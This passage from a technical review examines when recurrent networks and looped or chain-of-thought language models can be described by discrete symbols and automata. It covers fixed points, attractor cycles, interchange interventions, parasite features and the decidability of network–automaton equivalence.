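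The proofs assume that the states stay bounded and that no region's update has an eigenvalue of magnitude exactly 1. The result about cycles also assumes that the combined update around a cycle of regions has no such eigenvalue. The assumption about single regions doesn't guarantee this, since factors of 2 and 0.5 multiply to 1, but such an exact coincidence is very unlikely in a trained network.

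Brenner and colleagues loosely summarize the results as matching fixed points to fixed points, cycles to cycles and chaos to chaos. The third result actually covers all motion that never repeats, including the rotation of a point by an irrational fraction of a circle, which is not chaotic. Identifying chaos still requires measuring a Lyapunov exponent.

The results also don't show that the code is a faithful discrete description, or even that its regions form a generating partition. Brenner and colleagues acknowledge that different hidden states may share a symbol sequence, and accept this because avoiding it might require far too many regions. The transitions alone explain little in the Rössler network, where either of the two symbols can follow either one. The transition graph therefore allows every possible sequence, including ones that the network never produces. To predict the next symbol,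 an analyst needs the hidden state and the affine rule for its region. The useful description therefore combines a few symbols that select the rule with a vector of real numbers that the rule updates.

The proofs also apply only to the trained network, not to the system that produced the recordings. *Position* (2026) describes the code as preserving key topological properties of the underlying system, but if the network has learned the wrong dynamics, its code will reflect those instead. Brenner and colleagues say it is still an open question how to tell whether a network trained on real recordings has found a valid and minimal code.

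*From Redundancy to Minimality* (2026) measures the size of a code by the number of regions the network visits, not by the number of ReLU units, so the Lorenz network has three symbols even though its two ReLU units allow four. A code is minimal if no piecewise-linear network can reproduce the same dynamics with fewer visited regions. The paper uses the fixed points to reduce the number of regions in already trained networks.

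Other researchers mostly use almost-linear networks as convenient models of chaotic systems. *Continual Learning of Dynamical Systems in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) builds on them to learn new systems over time. *The Dynamic-Probabilistic Consistency Gap in Chaotic Surrogate Modeling* (2026) trains them on noisy data from a larger chaotic system, and also mentions uses in control and in studying how much nonlinearity a sequence model needs. *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (2026) points to an advantage that all these uses share. Once the symbol is known, the update is linear, so an analyst can calculate fixed points and cycles directly instead of searching for them numerically.

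## Language models that loop in hidden states or write out their steps

A standard transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers once, but a language model built from such layers can still be recurrent. It can apply the same layers to its hidden state several times before it produces a token, or it can write intermediate steps as text and read them back, which researchers call chain of thought. The hidden state stays a vector of real numbers when the model loops, but a model that writes out its steps has to choose each symbol from a finite list, so the partition of hidden states into symbols is part of the computation.

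### A block of layers in a loop

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped model called Huginn. It has three parts:

e = P(x)

s(i) = R(e, s(i−1)), for i = 1 to r, starting from random noise s(0)

p = C(s(r))

The prelude P turns the text x into vectors e. The recurrent block R updates the hidden state s in r loops, and the coda C turns the final state into a probability p for every next token. R receives the same e in every loop, so it acts as a recurrent network with a constant input, and the definition of a fixed point applies to it directly.

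Huginn's prelude and coda have two layers each and its looped block has four, so 32 loops amount to 132 layers. The model has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on about 800 billion tokens, using a random number of loops that averaged 32. When it could also write out its steps, it solved none of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K with one loop and 35 per cent with 32.

Geiping and colleagues plotted the hidden state's path for selected tokens along the six directions in which it varied most. Many paths converged to a point. Others went into an orbit, as at the token "3" in a question about a 3 egg omelette. A few, which they call sliders, drifted steadily in one direction. The same patterns appeared when they restarted the loop from several random states, so the patterns depend on the text and not on the starting noise. They suggest that orbits might help with arithmetic and that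 the model could use a slider to count loops. These suggestions rest only on the plots, since nobody disturbed an orbit to see whether the answer changed.

### Which loops reach a fixed point

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues ran four models for 128 loops. Huginn, Parcae and a converted version of Llama quickly approached a fixed point, but Ouro kept drifting. Ouro, introduced in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), receives the text only at the start, while the other three receive it again in every loop.

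At a fixed point of the whole block, the hidden state still changes from layer to layer but returns to the same value after each loop. A plot of the state after every layer would show a cycle even though the loop had converged.

Blayney and colleagues also found that only 0.02 per cent of tokens in the GSM8K test questions orbited, drifted or otherwise failed to converge in Huginn's loop. The figure rose to 0.14 per cent with the long instructions that Geiping and colleagues had used for their orbit plots. Large orbits therefore can't be Huginn's usual method for arithmetic. The count could have missed small orbits, because it included a path as converged if the path stayed within about 18 degrees of its final direction for 90 per cent of the loops.

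Repeating the text helps a loop to converge. If we leave out the nonlinear part, the update is affine:

s(i) = A · s(i−1) + B · e

If A is 0.25 and B · e is 3, the state approaches 4 from any starting value. If A is 1, the state increases by 3 in every loop. Blayney and colleagues tested this by training small versions of Parcae on at most 16 loops, setting A by hand to a single number. With A at 0.25, the models' predictions stayed about equally good for up to 128 loops. With A at 1, the hidden state kept growing and the predictions got worse beyond 16 loops. This is better evidence than a comparison of Huginn with Ouro, which differ in many other ways.

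Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, added noise to the models' starting states. Noise fifty times the size of the starting state had little effect on models that receive the text in every loop, such as Huginn. In models that receive the text once, such as Ouro, noise four times the size of the starting state led to broken or unrelated output. The comparison is uneven because Ouro's starting state is the text itself, so the noise damages the question, while Huginn's starting state is random anyway.

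The result confirms that where Huginn's loop ends up doesn't depend on where it started. Unlike the one-bit unit, the loop usually seems to have only one stable point for each input, so its final position holds no information that isn't in the text. If Huginn reasons in steps inside the loop, it must do so before reaching that point.

### Looping longer than in training

A model that gives its best answer before it settles has to stop at the right time. Ouro was trained with four loops. When Olszowiec and colleagues ran the 1.4-billion-parameter version for six, its accuracy at predicting the next token of the prompt fell from 60.5 to 58.0 per cent. Huginn's accuracy improved with each loop and then levelled off.

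In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026), a transformer block trained with three loops on paths of four points solved paths of 16 points after six loops, but failed with fewer or more loops, so a description of what the block computes has to include the number of loops.

In some newer designs, the dynamics determine when the model stops. The models in *Solve the Loop* (2026) repeat a block until the hidden state almost stops changing, and those in *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026) also stop on convergence.

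### Looking for steps inside the loop

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for readable steps in Huginn. They gave it problems such as (9 + 8) * 2 and told it to reply with only the answer, and it got 19 per cent right. If Huginn works through 2 * 3 + 1 in steps, the intermediate result 6 should become a leading candidate before the answer 7 does.

On 67 problems that Huginn solved, both numbers rose quickly in the early loops, with the final answer ahead. In most cases, the order reversed around the sixth loop. Lu and colleagues do not explain this reversal.

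Lu and colleagues' two decoding tools also disagreed. One applies the model's final readout directly to the hidden state, and the other runs the coda first. After the block's last layer, the direct readout produced words such as "friendships" and "impulse" where the coda produced digits. After the first layer, the direct readout produced more digits than the coda did. The tools may therefore have missed steps that were present. Lu and colleagues did not change any hidden states. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) describes a stronger method for looped transformers, which involves moving hidden states between loops, positions or examples and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

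Other evidence counts against a long chain of hidden steps. In six of the eight models that Olszowiec and colleagues studied, between 76 and 89 per cent of answer tokens already had their final form after the first loop. Huginn was more gradual, taking 8 to 11 of its 16 loops to settle 90 per cent of them. The leading token switched about as often on harder mathematics problems as on easier ones.

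*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) interprets a fixed point as the completion of reasoning, but a model can complete its reasoning and still give a wrong answer. Lu and colleagues found that, without written steps, Huginn solved 3.1 per cent of the GSM8K problems with four loops, 4.9 per cent with 32 and 4.6 per cent with 256. With written steps, it solved about 25 per cent.

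### What choosing a token does to errors

To write a token, a model scores every token in its vocabulary, chooses one and reads it back as the next input. Huginn's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so each token carries at most 16 bits, while the hidden state at each position has 5,280 numbers. Hidden states that lead to the same choice produce the same next input, so errors too small to change the choice disappear from that input. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) calls this effect "discretization-reset".

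The paper also considers models that feed back a vector instead of a token. If noise enters at every step and each step can multiply a difference by L, the expected squared error after M steps grows with

(1 − L^(2M)) / (1 − L²)

For L = 1.1 and 20 steps, this factor is about 211. For L = 0.5 it levels off at 1.33, so the paper's remark that errors accumulate even in stable models needs qualifying. But an update with L = 0.5 also brings the stored symbols closer together, as in the affine trackers.

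In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) analyses a system halfway between looping and writing. It feeds back an average of all the token vectors, weighted by their probabilities. A temperature T controls the weighting, and as T approaches zero the average becomes the single most likely token. If the model uses the same vectors for input and output, the derivative of one step is

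(1/T) · Σ · J

Here J is the Jacobian of the network and Σ measures how much the token vectors vary under the current probabilities. With only two tokens, represented by 0 and 1, Σ is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the second token. At T = 0.1, Σ/T is 10p(1 − p), the same expression as the slope of the one-bit unit. If the second token leads by 1 in score, this factor is about 0.0005 and an error almost vanishes. At a tie, the factor is 2.5, and lowering T further increases it without limit.

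Choosing a token removes small errors except near a tie, where even a tiny error can change which token the model writes. The next step then uses a wrong token just as it would a right one, and the token doesn't show that the choice was close. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) points out that a vector could hold several candidate steps at once. A model that writes out its steps has to commit to one, although it can write a correction later.

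*Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model that wrote some of its steps as tokens tolerated noise added to its hidden states better than Coconut, a method that feeds back only vectors. This is evidence that writing out steps helps, but the two methods also train the model differently, so tokens may not explain the whole difference.

Feedback can become chaotic when a model doesn't choose a single token at each step. Jones kept the prompt fixed, fed back one averaged vector at a time, and varied the temperature and a constant push to the hidden state. Models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters either repeated a loop of text or behaved chaotically, with a positive Lyapunov exponent. In the smallest model, grouping the same runs into different batches, which changes only the rounding, altered the text of 173 of 192 chaotic runs but only 7 of 192 periodic ones.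 Jones warns that ordinary generation is a different system, because its text keeps growing.

The evidence for chaos in ordinary written reasoning is weaker. *Chaos in reason* (2026) plots when the hidden state returns close to an earlier value, and the plots show stretches where two parts of its path stay close and then separate, as they would in a chaotic system. But a phrase that occurs twice with different continuations could produce the same pattern, so such plots can't show that small errors grow.

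### Counting with a written list

A transformer can recompute its hidden states from the text, so when a model writes out its steps, the text so far is an exact discrete description of its state. But the number of possible texts is unlimited, and working out the next token requires running the model. A more useful description would replace the text with something smaller, such as a count.

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, looked for such a count by scattering up to 20 short records through passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asking language models how many there were. In the shortest passages, the median accuracy of models that answered immediately fell from 100 per cent for three records to 30 per cent for ten and zero for 20. Writing out steps before answering raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

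When the models answer immediately, their attention spreads over all the records, but when they list the records one by one, some attention heads, the components that fetch information from earlier text, focus on the next record. The hidden states after each listed item also form clearer clusters. In Qwen3-8B, the nearest cluster centre gave the correct running count for 98 per cent of these states, compared with 46 per cent for states at the original records when it wrote no list.

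Shan and colleagues tested whether the model uses the count, which the clusters alone don't show. They switched off the heads that fetch the next record. In separate runs with unnumbered lists, they replaced the hidden states for item k − 1 with those for item k. The model would normally list record k next, but if it uses these states to keep its place, it should skip to record k + 1.

| Intervention and outcome | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
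|---|---|---|
| Selected heads off: rise in failures on the next item | 60 points | 80 points |
| Random heads off: rise in failures on the next item | 10 points | 6.7 points |
| Selected heads off: rise in wrong final counts | 100 points | 100 points |
| Random heads off: rise in wrong final counts | 36.7 points | 56.7 points |
| States copied from item k: record k + 1 comes next | 24 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
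| Own states copied back: record k + 1 comes next | 0 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

The failures on the next item are the clearest evidence for the role of the selected heads, because switching off random heads also made many final counts wrong. After a successful transfer, the models nearly always continued with record k + 2, so the copied states affected more than one step.

The transfer doesn't prove that the models store a number because, as Shan and colleagues acknowledge, the copied states also contain information about the record itself. A model that stores only the last record it listed, and then finds the next one in the passage, would skip ahead in the same way.

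Another intervention shows that the final answer comes mainly from the written list. Erasing the hidden states at the original records left accuracy at 97 per cent in Qwen and 70 per cent in Gemma. Erasing those in the written list reduced it to 1 per cent in Qwen and 15 per cent in Gemma.

Writing out steps as tokens protects a count from small disturbances between steps, but it can't restore a record that the model never listed. If each step fails independently with probability γ, the chance of counting N records correctly is (1 − γ)^N. With five records, Gemma's accuracy with written steps fell from 100 per cent to 43 per cent as the passages grew from 1,000 tokens to 20,000. By this formula, about 15 per cent of the steps failed in the longer passages, and the chance of counting ten records correctly would be 19 per cent.

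### Cycles under repeated paraphrasing

Written output can also settle into an attractor. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to paraphrase a sentence, then keep paraphrasing the result, for 15 rounds. Each round starts from the latest text alone, so that text is the system's entire state.

The models soon alternated between two similar versions. In one example, the description of a filibuster changed from "serves as a safeguard" to "acts as a protection" and back. Wang and colleagues measured this pattern as 1 minus the average edit distance between each text and the one two rounds earlier, so an exact two-step cycle scores 1. On English sentences, Llama3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o-mini 0.83 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86, so the cycles were approximate.

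Besides plotting their results, Wang and colleagues disturbed the process. The alternation survived changes of prompt, switches between four models and more random sampling. Editing 5 per cent of the text after each round lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.73 when they substituted synonyms and to 0.62 when they swapped words. Changes to the structure therefore weakened the cycle more than small changes of wording did.

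Their explanation is that paraphrasing is reversible. The previous version of a sentence is always a good paraphrase of the current one, so the model can easily return to it. When they required each new text to differ from the previous version as well as the current one, the cycle lengthened from two rounds to three, as this explanation predicts.

A fixed rule that rewrites texts of limited length must eventually repeat itself, like any finite table without input. The cycle is surprisingly short, partly because of how each paraphrase was selected. Wang and colleagues generated ten candidates in each round and kept the most probable one. When they kept less probable candidates, the alternation weakened, but the paraphrases also strayed further from the original meaning.

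## How to test whether a discrete description is faithful

The simplest test is to run the network and its discrete description on the same strings and compare their outputs. If they agree on 1,000 random strings, we can be 95 per cent confident that they disagree on less than about 0.3 per cent of strings from the same source. They may disagree more often on strings from another source. For example, suppose the network accepts only strings of the form a^n b^n. A random string of 20 a's and b's has about one chance in a million of being a^10 b^10, so a machine that rejects every string would almost certainly pass the test on such strings.

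Testing every string up to some length avoids sampling and gives a horizon, the length up to which the automaton is known to match the network. If we also know an upper limit on the number of functional states in the network, this kind of test can prove that the automaton is exact at every length. By a standard result about automata, if two machines with m and n states differ at all, they differ on some string of at most m + n − 2 symbols. For example, if a parity network has at most ten functional states, comparing it with the two-state parity machine on all 2,047 strings of up to ten symbols shows whether the two agree on every string. If the only known limit is the number of bit patterns, which is 2^64 for the counting network, there are far too many strings to test.

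Much longer strings test whether errors build up. A sample of them can reveal a short horizon but can't rule one out, so it helps to choose strings that are likely to expose errors. For the one-bit unit with pulses of size 2, random inputs may take a long time to produce the run of ten pulses that makes the table fail, but someone who had searched for the unit's fixed points would have reason to try such a run.

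### Decoding the symbols

Even if a description gives the same outputs as the network, the network may produce them differently. Researchers therefore train a classifier, called a probe, to read the proposed symbols off the hidden state. The probe's performance needs to be compared with a baseline. In the tanh networks that count down copies, for example, Dräger predicted the number of remaining steps from two directions in the hidden state with an R² of 0.73 to 0.98. In each network, none of 32 random pairs of directions did as well.

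As with the counts in LSTMs, decoding a symbol doesn't show that the network uses it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe a small network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output.

For a recurrent network, a stricter test that takes little extra work is to read the symbol with the probe, apply the transition table, and compare the result with the symbol the probe reads after the network's next step. This directly checks the condition for a faithful description on a sample of hidden states. It doesn't show which part of the hidden state the network uses, because the network could keep two copies of a symbol and use only one.

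### Swapping part of a computation

To find out whether a part of a network matters, we have to change that part. Geiger and colleagues do this with a method based on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. Under this theory, an algorithm correctly describes a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

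One example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y, stores the sum S at some location, and then adds z. This algorithm gives 6 on (1, 2, 3). On (4, 5, 6), S is 9. If we run the algorithm on (1, 2, 3) but replace S with 9, it gives 9 + 3 = 12.

We then do the same to the network. We run it on (1, 2, 3), replace the activity at the proposed location with the activity from the run on (4, 5, 6), and check whether the output is 12. If the location stores only x, the output will be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If the network ignores the location, the output will stay at 6. With single digits there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, so a computer could check every swap.

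In a recurrent network, swapping the whole hidden state adds nothing to a test of outputs. If we copy the state after 110 into another run and then feed in 01, the network must do exactly what it does on 11001, because its future depends only on the hidden state and the remaining inputs. Swapping only part of the state is informative. For the three-bit network, an eight-state table treats the memory as a single symbol. The claim that the network stores three separate bits is stronger, because it implies that we can copy one bit from another run without changing the other two.

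The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to measure how faithful an algorithm is, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses it to quantify approximate abstractions. This score also needs a baseline, because swaps that do nothing score 50 per cent if half of them should leave the output unchanged.

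*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) emphasises that the score also depends on the choice of inputs and swaps. Giving each variable a 10 per cent chance of being replaced is a milder test than giving each a 50 per cent chance. The paper's simplest formula requires 738 swaps to estimate the average score to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, and about 18,400 to estimate it to within 1 point. The formula assumes that the researcher fixes the number of swaps in advance instead of stopping when the score looks good. Even when the estimate of the average is precise, the description may always fail on a rare input.

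An approximate description of a network can be more useful than an exact one. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) considers a network that almost implements an algorithm for comparing objects but treats one unequal pair as equal. A second algorithm with this exception built in would match the network exactly. The simpler algorithm may still explain more, because it lets us call the exception a mistake and may better predict what the network does on new inputs.

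### Matching any algorithm to any network

Before a swap, researchers usually apply a reversible map to the hidden state, such as the rotation that Grant and colleagues used for counts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

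- The possible inputs form a list, even if the list is infinite.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states.
- Every layer has hidden states that lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.

If every input has its own hidden state, that state identifies the input, so the map can look up the value each of the algorithm's variables would have for it. After a swap, the map can return a hidden state that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires, so the map, rather than the network, carries out the algorithm.

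The second assumption fits poorly with the networks that most resemble automata. At a computer's precision, a network can merge two strings into exactly the same hidden state. No map can then recover the difference between them, so an algorithm that depends on that difference can't match the network.

In experiments, however, the problem appeared even in networks that couldn't solve the task. Sutter and colleagues gave language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. Their proposed algorithm picks the answer from the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear map, it matched randomly initialised models, which had learned nothing, in 100 per cent of swaps. With a linear map, the score roughly followed the model's ability to do the task during training.

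But the flexible map scored low when the names in the test sentences differed from those used to fit it. Sutter and colleagues therefore suggest that generalisation should play a crucial role in such analyses. They also consider it reasonable to allow only linear maps when there is reason to believe the network stores the relevant information linearly, but they could not justify this restriction in general.

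Geiger, Harding and Icard reply that the unrestricted match is real but often explains little. An experimenter can use it to control the network, though the necessary changes may be extremely complicated. They compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Putnam and Searle that loose definitions of computation make it trivial for a physical system to implement a program. Geiger, Harding and Icard think a good explanation has to predict behaviour on inputs the analyst hasn't tried, and which maps do this may depend on the network and the task.

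Restricting the map to rotations doesn't completely remove the problem. Suppose a language model writes "are" if a number n in its hidden state is positive and "is" if n is negative. Another number in the hidden state, g, is −1 for a male subject and 1 for a female one, but no later computation uses it. After "The man next to the counter", g is −1, and after "The woman next to the counter", g is 1. In both cases n is −0.5, so the model writes "is".

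If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, they become g + n and n − g, apart from scale. In the man's run, g + n = −1.5 and n − g = 0.5. If we replace g + n with the woman's value of 0.5, n becomes (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5 and the model writes "are". Gender seems to control the verb, although the model never uses gender. Comparing ordinary outputs exposes this case, which is a good reason to run both tests.

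Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Parasite Features*, their name for such false variables. They also found parasite features in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Passing the swap test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a faithful description. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under interventions does not show where the network represents each variable.

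### Sequences stored by magnitude

Linear maps can also miss a real mechanism. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained GRUs to read up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 kinds, and then repeat them. In the smallest networks, they found that a token has the same direction in the hidden state at every position in the sequence, and its magnitude shows the position. They had expected each position to have its own set of directions.

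For example, let token a be (1, 0) and token b be (0, 1), and represent a two-token sequence as the first token plus 0.1 times the second. Then ab is (1, 0.1) and ba is (0.1, 1). Both positions use the same directions, so no direction belongs to the second position alone. To read the sequence, the network outputs the strongest token, receives it back as input and subtracts it, which leaves the next token strongest. To change ab into aa, an experimenter adds 0.1 × (a − b), or (0.1, −0.1), and gets (1.1, 0).

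Csordás and colleagues tested three kinds of intervention. Two used linear maps, one for single tokens and one for pairs of neighbouring tokens. The third replaced a token at the magnitude for its position. The table gives the percentage of interventions that produced the intended sequence:

| Hidden units | Single tokens, linear | Pairs of tokens, linear | Single tokens, by magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
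| 48 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

The small networks repeat 95 to 97 per cent of sequences perfectly, yet an analyst who tried only linear maps would have concluded that they don't store separate tokens. Ordinary probes, including nonlinear ones, also failed, but a probe that removed one token at a time was 98 per cent accurate. The magnitude map is nonlinear, but it is much less suspicious than an arbitrary map because it is limited to one vector per token and a simple rule for scaling that vector.

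The result for large networks is harder to interpret because both kinds of intervention succeed. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the magnitude map can imitate how these networks' gates close one after another. So far, the evidence for storage by magnitude alone comes only from small GRUs on this task.

### Which comparisons a computer can settle

Comparing a network with an automaton can be very hard, even without looking inside the network. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) studied networks and automata that assign a probability or other weight to every string. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class NP, and an EXP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class EXP. EXP-hard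 problems provably need exponential time in the worst case.

| Question | Assumptions about the network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does it give every string the same weight as the automaton? | One ReLU layer, unlimited precision | Undecidable |
| How far apart are they, by any measure of distance? | Same | No algorithm can compute it |
| Does it give any string that the automaton accepts a weight above a threshold? | Same | Undecidable |
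| Do they agree on all strings up to length m? | Same | EXP-hard |
| Do they differ by more than c on any string? | Probabilities add up to 1, any computable activation function | Decidable |
| Do they differ by more than c on any string up to a given length? | Same, and also LSTMs, GRUs and finite precision | NP-hard |

The first result relies on the fact that these networks can simulate any program. Marzouk and de la Higuera start with a one-state automaton that gives a string of n a's the probability 1/2^(n+1). They then build a network that runs a program in its hidden units and gives the same probabilities as the automaton unless the program halts. The network therefore matches the automaton if and only if the program never halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every program. An analyst may still be able to prove a match for one particular network. Marzouk and de la Higuera left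 open whether the result also holds for sigmoid and tanh networks.

The EXP-hardness result depends on writing the limit m in binary, where one million takes only 20 digits. For strings of a's alone, an analyst can run the network for a million steps. The theorem rules out a general method that is much faster.

In the decidable case, a simple algorithm lists the strings one by one and adds up their probabilities under the network and under the automaton until both totals reach at least 1 − c. Every remaining string then has a probability of at most c under both, so its two probabilities can differ by at most c. But this guarantee is weak for long strings. In the one-state example, all strings of ten or more a's together have a probability of about 0.00098. A network could distribute that probability among them in any way and still be within 0.001 of the automaton on every string.

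### Dynamics, approximation and verification

How much a mismatch matters depends on what the description is for. Van Gelder (1995), in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?*, argued that dynamics can be the proper explanation and not just the machinery underneath one. His main example is the centrifugal governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Its spinning arms rise as the engine speeds up, partly closing the steam valve. A computer could control the speed by measuring it, comparing it with a target, calculating a correction and repeating. The governor has no such steps. The arms' angle and the engine's speed continuously affect each other, so equations for their joint motion explain the device. Van Gelder suggested that cognition may work more like the governor than the computer.

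Paul Smolensky's *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988) gives symbols a larger role. It argues that the numerical equations of a neural network's units describe the network precisely, while symbolic rules approximate what these equations produce, much as Newtonian mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. The rules can be very accurate under favourable conditions and break down elsewhere. Kolen objected to exact symbols for a different reason, the observer's choice of partition.

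Marzouk and de la Higuera see a practical reason to extract an automaton: in fields such as security and health, a system can need a formal specification before it is approved. A checker can examine every state of a small automaton, but not every continuous state of a network. Carmantini (2017), in *Dynamical Systems Theory for Transparent Symbolic Computation in Neuronal Networks*, instead builds networks from given machines, so the correspondence is known from the start.

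### Applying a proof to the network

Suppose an analyst extracts an automaton from a network that controls a door and proves that the automaton never opens the door before receiving the code. This proof applies only to the automaton, and the analyst can't confirm that it holds for the network by running a single string. If the analyst had instead found a string that makes the automaton open the door too early, they could run that string to see whether the network has the same fault.

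To apply a proof about the automaton to the network, the analyst must also show how closely the two match. Suppose the proof shows that the automaton never opens the door too early. If the two agree on all strings up to length 50, the network won't open the door too early within the first 50 symbols either. If they agreed on 1,000 random strings, then with 95 per cent confidence the network opens the door too early on less than about 0.3 per cent of such strings, but an intruder won't choose strings at random. If the automaton has at most a 0.001 chance of departing from the network at each step, the chance that it does so within 100 steps is at most 10 per cent.

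To guarantee that the description holds for strings of any length, we have to show that the network leaves a symbol's region only when the table specifies it. For the one-bit unit with pulses of size 1, suppose the low region runs from 0 to 0.03. The update always increases with h, so we only have to check the top of the region. With a pulse, 0.03 goes to σ(0.3 − 4), or about 0.024. Without one, it goes to about 0.009. Both values are inside the region, so a unit that starts low stays low forever. This remains true with an error of up to 0.005 at every step, which covers rounding and small amounts of noise. With pulses of size 2, no low region of this kind exists.
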